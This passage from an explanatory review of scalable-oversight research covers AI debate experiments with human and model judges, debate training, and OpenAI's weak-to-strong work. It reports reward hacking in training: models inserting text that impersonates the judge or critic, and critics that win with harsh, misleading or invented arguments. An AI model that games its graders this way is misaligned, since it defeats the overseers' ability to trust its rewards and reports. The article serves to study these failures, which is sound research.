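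Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. But consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to about 56% and raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the score after consultancy.

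Recchia, who led the experiments on confirmation bias, also co-authored *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which studies debate in free prose. The human experiments described here all use this kind of debate, whereas the theorists' guarantees apply to structured protocols.

The largest of these experiments by number of judges came mainly from Buenos Aires. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five conditions and gave each person only one question to judge. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had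 never existed might have to judge a statement about American policy toward them in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after). In another condition, participants read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic, and 58.4% of them were right. That figure is similar to the main result but not reliably above chance.

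The study gives good evidence that people revised wrong answers after a debate, but weaker evidence that debate left them with reliable judgement. The 16-point rise is a net gain of 15 correct answers, from 38 to 53 among 92 people. Participants started well below the 50% that guessing would produce, so accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had only confused them into guessing. With 92 people, the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

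Groups did better than individuals. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and reached 65.3% when confident people's votes counted for more. Talking the debate over in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Voudouris and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, warn on theoretical grounds that a judge's consistent errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they suggest diverse juries as a remedy. Carro and colleagues' results with human judges support combining independent votes, but they don't show how a jury would cope with debaters trained to exploit its biases.

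### Why the results differ

| Study | Judges | What put the judge at a disadvantage | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | 90 seconds with the story | 71.7% (half the questions) | 73.3% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | Five minutes with the story | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | No access to the story | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
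| Khan and colleagues | 21 | No access to the story | 88% | 78% after consultancy, 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Little expertise, strong opinions | 70.1% | 63.2% before debate, 60.0% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 in the main debate condition | Little knowledge, often a false belief | 57.6% | 41.3% before debate, 48.8% after consultancy |

Information asymmetry explains much of the pattern. Parrish's judges could look in the story themselves, so the arguments added little. Judges who couldn't see the story started near 50% and depended on the debaters for all their evidence, so a debate that only brought out the right quotations would have helped them a lot. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate works better when it supplies information the judge lacks than when it has to change an existing belief. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, with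 models as judges, debate beat direct answering when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and gave mixed results when they didn't.

Debate length is a weaker explanation. Michael's debates ran longer than Parrish's, and a third of the judges' mistakes came when they stopped too early. But Parrish's second turn made no difference, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that a model judge did equally well with one turn and two. Michael and colleagues also let judges ask questions, used more skilled debaters and didn't let judges read the story, so their results don't show how much the extra rounds contributed on their own.

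Parrish and colleagues found that arguments don't help someone who already has the best quotations from both sides. The later studies compared debate with consultancy, with unaided judges or with judges' earlier answers, and none of these comparisons separates the value of the arguments from the value of the evidence they contain. Adding a group that sees both sides' quotations without the arguments would separate the two, and would be easy to do in Khan's design.

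Consultancy is also a demanding test for the judge because the consultant is wrong half the time. Based on the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood, which averages to 60%. If the consultant had been right 70% of the time and judges had trusted it to the same degree, they would have scored about 70%, the same as with debate. With an even more accurate consultant, they would have done better than with debate, and they would probably have learned to trust the consultant more.

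Consultancy fixes the error rate at one half because it is meant as a worst case, and the equal split stops judges from succeeding by trusting the consultant blindly. Its format is realistic because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, an overseer in practice is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But it is unrealistic to assume that a deployed model would be wrong as often as right.

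### What each study took from the others

Early work at NYU supplied most of the materials. Parrish, Bowman and others there helped create QuALITY. The one-turn study released 2,944 arguments about 112 stories, and the two-turn study used these as opening statements and added rebuttals to them. Michael and colleagues took their questions from the published version of QuALITY and released the code for their debating platform, along with a dataset of their debates for training models.

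Khan and colleagues reused the reading task, the hidden story and the consultancy baseline. Their tool for marking verified quotations resembles one that Ansh Radhakrishnan had used at Anthropic. In his *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes an agenda developed jointly at NYU and Anthropic, and thanks Michael, Khan and several of their co-authors. NYU and Anthropic exchanged ideas, and it would be hard to give either sole credit.

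Rahman and Carro dropped QuALITY but kept consultancy. Carro and colleagues also followed Rahman in sorting judges by their prior beliefs. Both teams published their code and data and printed their prompts, as Michael and Khan had done. None of these teams needed a model's weights to stage debates for human judges, because they could use their AI debaters through ordinary paid services. Carro and colleagues did need weights for a separate experiment, in which they used open-weight models as judges and altered the models' internal workings to give them particular beliefs.

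The six studies are not fully independent, because most of them share authors. Bowman co-wrote both Parrish studies, the Michael study and the Khan study, and Michael co-wrote the Rahman study. Khan's experiment comes closest to replicating an earlier one, but it used different debaters and judges and shared an author with the original. The study by Carro and colleagues has no author in common with the other five, but its final accuracy results are the least convincing.

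### What researchers still disagree about

Debate should also meet Recchia and colleagues' standard that a method should beat simply reading the model's own answer. In Khan's experiment, a language model with the whole story answered 92.5% of questions correctly, while human judges reached 88% after debates. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, but they suggest that a person who accepted an honest model's answer would have done at least as well as one who judged a debate. Supporters of debate can reply that the method is meant for models that can't be assumed to be honest. To test it for that purpose, they need an experiment where the model is usually right but sometimes misleading, and the judge doesn't know how often.

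Another dispute is about what debate rewards. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debate gives models an incentive to be persuasive, which may not help the judge find the truth. In Khan's results, more persuasive debaters did help judges answer questions about short stories, but this doesn't settle whether they would help when no quotation can expose a false claim. None of the six human experiments tests obfuscated arguments either. A question about a story of a few thousand words leaves little room for a flaw that neither side can find.

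Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods, and propose a common benchmark for comparing methods. Their criticism also applies to the human studies, because those studies compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after hearing from a consultant who is wrong half the time, and CriticGPT's reviews of code, for example, offer no equivalent comparison.

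An NYU project tried to test human judges who had much less general expertise than the debaters, with no hidden text, by having people who could not program judge debates about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the team ran two pilots and then dropped the project in that form. Models trained with RLHF or RLAIF, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. On harder questions, they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but they may still be reluctant to argue for falsehoods. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to argue consistently from its assigned position because they expected that a model trained to be truthful might otherwise start agreeing with its opponent.

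## Does training models to debate make them more accurate, and who has tested it?

The studies with human judges tested whether people decide better after a debate. The 2018 proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts, so the main measure of success is how often the trained model's own answers are right. The model's accuracy can improve even if the judge's doesn't, because a judge that makes many mistakes may still reward right answers more often than wrong ones.

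The strongest evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind. Debate training there produced slightly more accurate answers than RLAIF, and it prevented the drop in accuracy seen as RLAIF continued. Smaller projects outside the labs have found some of the same benefits, but they have also found critics that win by misleading the judge.

### One step of training

Most recent projects use a proposer and a critic instead of two debaters with rival answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both roles on competition mathematics. A training step goes as follows:

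1. As proposer, the model reasons privately about a problem, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As critic, the same model reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge model reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remainder. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
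5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely in each role.

The system generates several critiques of one solution to test which critiques work. To train the proposer, it generates several solutions to the same problem and a critique of each. The rewards don't use the true answers.

When a critic exposes an error that might otherwise have fooled the judge, the proposer's reward falls, so the proposer does better by solving the problem correctly. But the critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge that a correct solution is wrong. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues accept some misleading criticism because they would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. The danger is that false criticism succeeds so often that the proposer's reward no longer depends on being right.

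### Earlier experiments trained arguments, not answers

Radhakrishnan's team at Anthropic (2023) and Arnesen, Rein and Michael at NYU (2024) also trained models to debate. Both used two-choice questions from QuALITY and told each debater which answer to defend, so half of the assigned answers were wrong. Because the debaters did not choose their answers, these experiments could show only whether training them helped the judge, not whether it made the debaters more accurate.

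After Arnesen and colleagues at NYU trained debaters to win, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training single advisers to persuade the judge brought no such gain. They trained the models on pairs of more and less successful arguments, which is simpler than the repeated play described above.

Google DeepMind's 2024 study used model judges but did not train any models. In some of its debates, one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it, which is close to the proposer-critic format of the later projects.

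### What happened when Google DeepMind trained a proposer and critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In RLAIF, the same judge read only the solution. The other method rewarded the model for matching the true answer, which gave an approximate upper limit.

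Under RLAIF, accuracy peaked early and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

Accuracy rose more slowly with debate, but it levelled off at a higher point and stayed there. The judge also remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

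| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers as reward | 77.3% |

The reported 45% performance gap recovered comes from these peaks:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on true answers. The usual PGR, as used in weak-to-strong experiments, would instead start from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%. By that measure, debate would have recovered about 76% of the gap and RLAIF about 56%. The 45% figure is stricter because it leaves out the gains RLAIF had already made.

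A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not decline later. On a real task without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method whose accuracy falls after its peak is risky even if the peak is high.

The evidence comes from three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

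The debate runs also trained more slowly, which could by itself delay reward hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. However, accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not fall afterwards. Contests between earlier and later versions of the two roles also suggested that both had largely stopped improving by then. An RLAIF run with the same slow schedule would show how much of the protection against reward hacking came from the debate itself.

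Other attempts to help the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, hacking began sooner than under ordinary RLAIF. Requiring the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall more steeply afterward.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, RLAIF went wrong sooner. Debate held up better, and better still when the proposer could reply to the critique, though this reply had made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge.

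In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers concede that this was a mild test, because an instruction to mislead is probably easier to train away than a learned habit of deception.

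### Why did another team's critic fool the judge?

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent project that Wells and colleagues carried out in MATS, a research fellowship outside the labs. That team trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to debate competition math problems from a public dataset. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model from Meta.

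The proposer's accuracy rose during training and, as the team had expected, ended up higher than with a single adviser but lower than with rewards based on true answers. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the three methods gave similar results.

But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional language. In debates with two critiques, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then criticize it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the smaller judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer kept improving anyway, presumably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one.

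The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team put more effort into the debate prompts than into the single-adviser prompts. Wells and colleagues therefore present the result as an illustration, not a comparison of methods.

Although the two studies' headlines differ, in both the proposer became more accurate and the critic learned some bad arguments. In the Google DeepMind study, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. It also used bold type and capital letters, and it invented quotations when arguing before the weakened judge. The studies differ in how much the bad arguments misled the judge.

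The limit on critique length is the best-supported explanation. Google DeepMind held critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. But Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or more than 500 words, and their proposer's accuracy did not collapse, so length can't account for everything. A critic limited to 100 words may also be unable to explain a subtle error.

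Kenton and colleagues emphasise how difficult the problems were. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the public set's problems and judge solutions to them well, so neither role had much to learn. This explanation is plausible, because a critic facing mostly correct solutions can raise its reward only by getting the judge to reject them. Google DeepMind's problems were harder, so its critic had real errors to find. But neither team varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

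The strength of the judge also matters. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the smaller judge's decisions got worse faster than the larger one's, and Google DeepMind's weakened judge became less reliable than its normal one. But even the larger judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment gradually rejected more correct solutions, so a better judge might not have solved the problem.

Other differences remain untested. Google DeepMind used more capable models and updated all their parameters during training. Wells and colleagues suspected that speaking last gave their critic an unfair advantage, but the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment, so that alone can't be the explanation. With only one seed, chance may also have played a part. Because Wells and colleagues' models and problems are public, other groups could repeat the experiment with a 100-word limit or harder problems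 and see whether the judge stays accurate.

### Does the critic need training?

Training two roles against each other is difficult and slow. A simpler approach would be to train only the proposer and give the judge a critique from an ordinary model. Arcadia Alignment, a research group outside the labs, studied this approach without training either role.

Its researchers used best-of-N selection, generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Open-weight models acted as judges. The researchers then calculated which solutions would win under weaker or stronger selection, as a stand-in for less or more training.

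If N solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to N (best), and a selector draws n of them at random with replacement and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the solution with rank r is:

(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and a single draw, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top solution's chance rises to about 18%. The critic's selection works the same way but favours the critiques that most lower the judge's opinion of the solution. The researchers could therefore strengthen the selection on one side without changing the other.

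They tested 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, grid puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. When the judge saw only the solution, stronger selection made the programming answers less accurate even as the judge approved more of them, but it raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic reduced the harm on programming and proofs. Adding a reply from the proposer further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

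Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment does not rule out that training the critic helps, because its estimates were too noisy to detect a small effect and the selection may have been too weak to reveal one. One analyst who later commented on the results attributed most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging, which gives a steadier score than any single critique.

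One of the published examples shows that strong selection can reward a critique with a false calculation. A program had to calculate how many random moves, on average, it takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. For two arms with one point each, the proposed formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6, so it missed the error. The strongest critique gave 4 as the right value and completely convinced the judge. The researchers present this as a successful counterexample, but the right value is 5: one move to reach the first point, then an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was right that the formula was wrong, but accepted a false calculation.

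Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, suggest that training matters. Debates with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF, and sometimes did worse, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

The difference may arise because training puts more pressure on the proposer than best-of-N selection does. Best-of-N selection can choose only among responses the model already gives, and it treats each question separately. Over thousands of training updates, a proposer can learn a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a frozen critic cannot adapt to it. Google DeepMind's experiment with a smaller set of problems fits this explanation, because learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Neither team has tested the explanation directly.

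The selection method was also fairly expensive. Arcadia Alignment estimates about $500 per question for the debaters and $3 for the judge, which would come to roughly $14,000 for 28 questions. Wells and colleagues estimated about $250 for 100 steps of training with their smaller model. Selection lets outsiders study commercial models they cannot train, but it works best with judges that return log-probabilities, because a few yes-or-no verdicts leave many solutions tied.

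### When does a critic help a weak judge?

In all of these experiments, the quality of the reward depends on how well the judge uses the critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when a critique improves the judge's verdict. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, a small organisation outside the labs, and Goyal is independent.

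One study paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem. One debater proposed an answer, and the other, the critic, could agree with it. The study compared debate with a single adviser that, unlike an ordinary consultant, defended its own answer.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything gets a low score even if most of the answers are right. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, though one of those gains shrank to about 7 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Debate had no reliable effect in the other two pairings.

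Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is the more dangerous kind of error in training.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the pairings where debate failed. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the judge did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

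The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the study can't show whether each is necessary. The same team's update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), also casts doubt on the second condition. It reports that judges in three pairings did much worse when the critic was wrong, and the team suspects that the judges were mostly adopting the critic's opinion. This is not conclusive, because questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. But if the team is right, debate worked in these experiments largely by passing on the opinion of a better-informed model, and it would give little protection against a critic that misleads on purpose.

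The update adds mathematics and counts five successes in eight pairings, but one of the five depends on the choice of comparison. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after hearing an adviser defend an answer, and 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. Debate therefore beat the adviser's defence but did not improve on seeing the solution alone. Recchia and colleagues required human judges to improve on that second baseline, and debate clearly does so in four of the eight pairings.

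Julian Michael, who led the NYU experiments with human debaters, objected in a comment that the macro-F1 score might favour debate, because judges agree more readily with a single adviser. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which showed gains of 2.5 to 10.9 points in the same five pairings. Michael also argued that a critic that may agree with the proposer is not an adversary, so the experiment tests an assisted grader rather than debate as Irving and colleagues meant it. The team accepted that its format was not adversarial and said it wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training.

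When Carro and colleagues used models as judges, the effect of debate on accuracy varied with the judge. The topics and debater model were the same as in the team's experiments with people. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.8% of the time before the debates and 90.4% after them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would score by guessing.

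These results broadly fit the conditions Elasky and colleagues propose. The commercial judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little, and a small model may be unable to check what it reads. But Carro and colleagues did not measure how well the debaters could classify the statements, so this is an interpretation.

Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold a true or false belief about each topic. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it started from the true belief (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it started from the false one (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from the false belief, improved from 3.5% to only 20.2%. Larger panels of judges did not reliably help, and forcing three copies of the same model to agree made them less accurate. But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from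 58.3% to 64.3%.

Elasky and colleagues suggest checking before training whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what it is told. These checks would take little compute compared with a training run. Passing them would not guarantee success, because training changes the critic. In Wells and colleagues' work, the judge became unreliable only after the critic had learned how to influence it.

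A better critic helps only if it can persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train the critic, it learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well. It learned much more slowly to persuade the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too rarely changed its first judgement.

### An attempt at the version with stronger guarantees

None of the training experiments above used prover-estimator debate, which theorists proposed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), both Harvard students at the time, tried to train models with it in *When Debate Fails*, which they presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

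The experiments tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading questions from QuALITY. The prover broke down the claim that a given answer was correct, the estimator assigned probabilities, and a commercial model checked the final claim against the text. The estimator learned from the Brier score of its probabilities, and the prover from rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

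Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest model's estimator stayed at about 60% accuracy, and its prover barely changed from the original model and kept losing. The prover's claims were often unrelated to the claim it was supposed to break down. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave estimates close to 50% at every stage, even though it had access to the passage.

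Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their broad conclusion that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. They acknowledge that they used small models, shallow debates and limited computing power; the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The prover hardly changed, so the experiment could not show where the incentives lead. It does show that a model needs to be able to break a claim into relevant parts before this kind of training can start.

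### Who ran the 2026 projects, and what can others rerun?

| Project | Debaters and judge | Tasks | Main result | What others can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (lab) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class debaters, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge | Private competition mathematics | Peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% with RLAIF | Prompts and the judge model, but not the problems, the trained model or the training algorithm |
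| Wells and colleagues (outside) | Qwen3-30B debaters, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B judge | Public competition mathematics | Better proposals, but critics that misled the judge | Open-weight models, public problems, prompts and sample debates |
| Arcadia Alignment (outside) | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 debaters, open-weight judges | 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions | Adding a critic often helped; selecting stronger critiques brought no clear gain | Prompts, public question sets and open-weight judges |
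| Elasky and colleagues (outside) | Stronger and weaker models from the same family | Programming and puzzles, later mathematics | Better verdicts in five of eight pairings | Public question sets, and open-weight models for programming and mathematics |
| Guan and Hou (outside) | Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, commercial models to check final claims | QuALITY | Almost no learning | Open-weight models and public questions |
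| Carro and colleagues (outside) | Claude Opus 4.5 debaters, eight different judges | 100 statements about science and technology | Gains for some judges and losses for others | Code, data and prompts |

Only Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Guan and Hou updated model weights. The other three projects measured how critique or debate affects the answers or verdicts of existing models.

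The outside projects have some ties to one another and to the labs. Jacob Pfau was a co-author on both the project by Wells and colleagues and the one at Arcadia Alignment. Elasky and colleagues built on the code Arnesen wrote at NYU, and they followed advice from Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind to let their critic choose its side.

The projects' scores are also hard to compare. Kenton and colleagues report the proposer's accuracy and the judge's reliability, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, and Carro and colleagues compare the judge's accuracy before and after debate. In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a benchmark that offers a common measure, which is how much more a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge. This would suit the training question well, because a protocol that rewards deception more than truth will train a model to deceive,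 however accurate the judge was at the start.

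## What did OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment show, and what did it release?

Weak-to-strong research examines what a stronger model learns from a supervisor with poor judgement, whereas sandwiching and debate are attempts to improve that judgement. Weak-to-strong work began in December 2023, when Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to supervise models as large as GPT-4.

The large models nearly always became more accurate than their supervisors. The gain was large on language benchmarks, uneven on chess puzzles and small on the task that most resembles training a real assistant. OpenAI published code for a simplified version of the work, but the best-known results depend on models that OpenAI did not release with it.

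### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns and colleagues used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. All of them shared GPT-4's general architecture and training data, but the computing used to train them varied by a factor of ten million. The set did not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this set.

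Most of the experiments used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned every question into a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, with equal numbers of each answer so that guessing would score 50%. They then split the examples in half, keeping related questions together. They trained the weak supervisor on the correct labels for one half and used it to estimate the probability of a "yes" for each example in the other half. The strong student trained on those probabilities. The researchers then tested both models and the strong ceiling on fresh questions to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR).

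The split matters because the supervisor would look unrealistically accurate on questions whose answers it had already seen.

In the chess experiments, the model had to write the best next move in puzzles from the website Lichess. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. In the reward-modelling experiments, the model had to predict which of two responses a human labeller had preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT's reward models. The researchers measured the resulting reward model's accuracy but did not train an assistant with it.

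### Results on the three tasks

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | PGR falls | Intermediate models |
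| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low | Extra training on the conversations |

A stronger supervisor raised PGR on both the language benchmarks and chess. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes.

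The chess results are weaker than a positive PGR suggests. GPT-4's training data included many chess games, so the larger models could solve some puzzles without being trained on puzzles. Some students scored lower after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than they had before. PGR compares a student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, so it can be positive even when the weak labels have made the model worse.

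Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, and the poor result there led Burns and colleagues to write in 2023 that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the 2024 conference version, they changed this to "may scale poorly". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment did not include the reinforcement learning step and its labels came from small models instead of people.

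### Letting the student disagree

A student that trains only on weak labels has a reason to copy the supervisor's mistakes, since copying them improves its score in training. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagrees. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the number that training tries to make smaller, and theirs is:

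L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is an example, f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability. The student's own answer, f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE stands for cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits its target. The loss is a weighted average of how far the student's prediction is from the supervisor's label and how far it is from the student's own 1-or-0 answer. The weight on the student's own answer is α.

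Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student down toward 30%. If α is 0.75 and the student's 80% is above the threshold, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly instead of lowering it.

The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learns from the supervisor what the task is before its own predictions count for much. The researchers also adjusted the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", because their datasets were balanced.

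With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But in their introduction, Burns and colleagues report that plain training recovers about half of the gap between GPT-4 and a GPT-2-level supervisor, and that the confidence loss raises this to nearly 80%. The improvement could therefore be about 30 points or about 55, depending on which baseline applies. In the announcement, they say the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is still well short of GPT-4.

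Two measurements support the idea that the loss works by reducing imitation. With plain training and a large gap between the models, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point, which the researchers could find only by checking the true labels, gave a PGR about 15 points higher than stopping based on the weak labels. With the confidence loss, the gain was only about 5 points, so learning the supervisor's errors did less harm. Students trained with the loss also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student agreed with the true labels more often than with its supervisor, though it had never trained on the true labels.

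The method did slightly worse than plain training with small students, and on some datasets it made no difference or made results worse. It did not work on ChatGPT preference data. It also depends on knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, which is practical only when there are few possible answers. Because the extra term contains no information about the truth, it presumably strengthens a student's confident mistakes as readily as its confident correct answers.

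### Smaller steps, and practice without labels

Another method, bootstrapping, moves from supervisor to student in several small steps rather than one large one. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels fresh data for an even larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models.

Bootstrapping worked on chess, especially for the largest students. With plain training, accuracy stopped improving as the student got larger, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. It brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. The researchers' explanation is that bootstrapping helps where large gaps are the problem. On chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps did better than one large one. On the other two tasks, PGR did not fall as the gap grew, so smaller steps had little to fix.

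For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad responses but not the human ratings. They hoped this would make the relevant knowledge easier to draw out when the student later trained on weak labels. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the strong ceiling got the same preparation. Combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, it brought PGR to 30–40%. Nobody could use that combination on a real task, because finding the ideal moment requires the true labels. People or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may also have picked up some knowledge from their text.

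### How the setup differs from people supervising superhuman AI

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on each of the two gaps described earlier between their setup and the supervision of future models.

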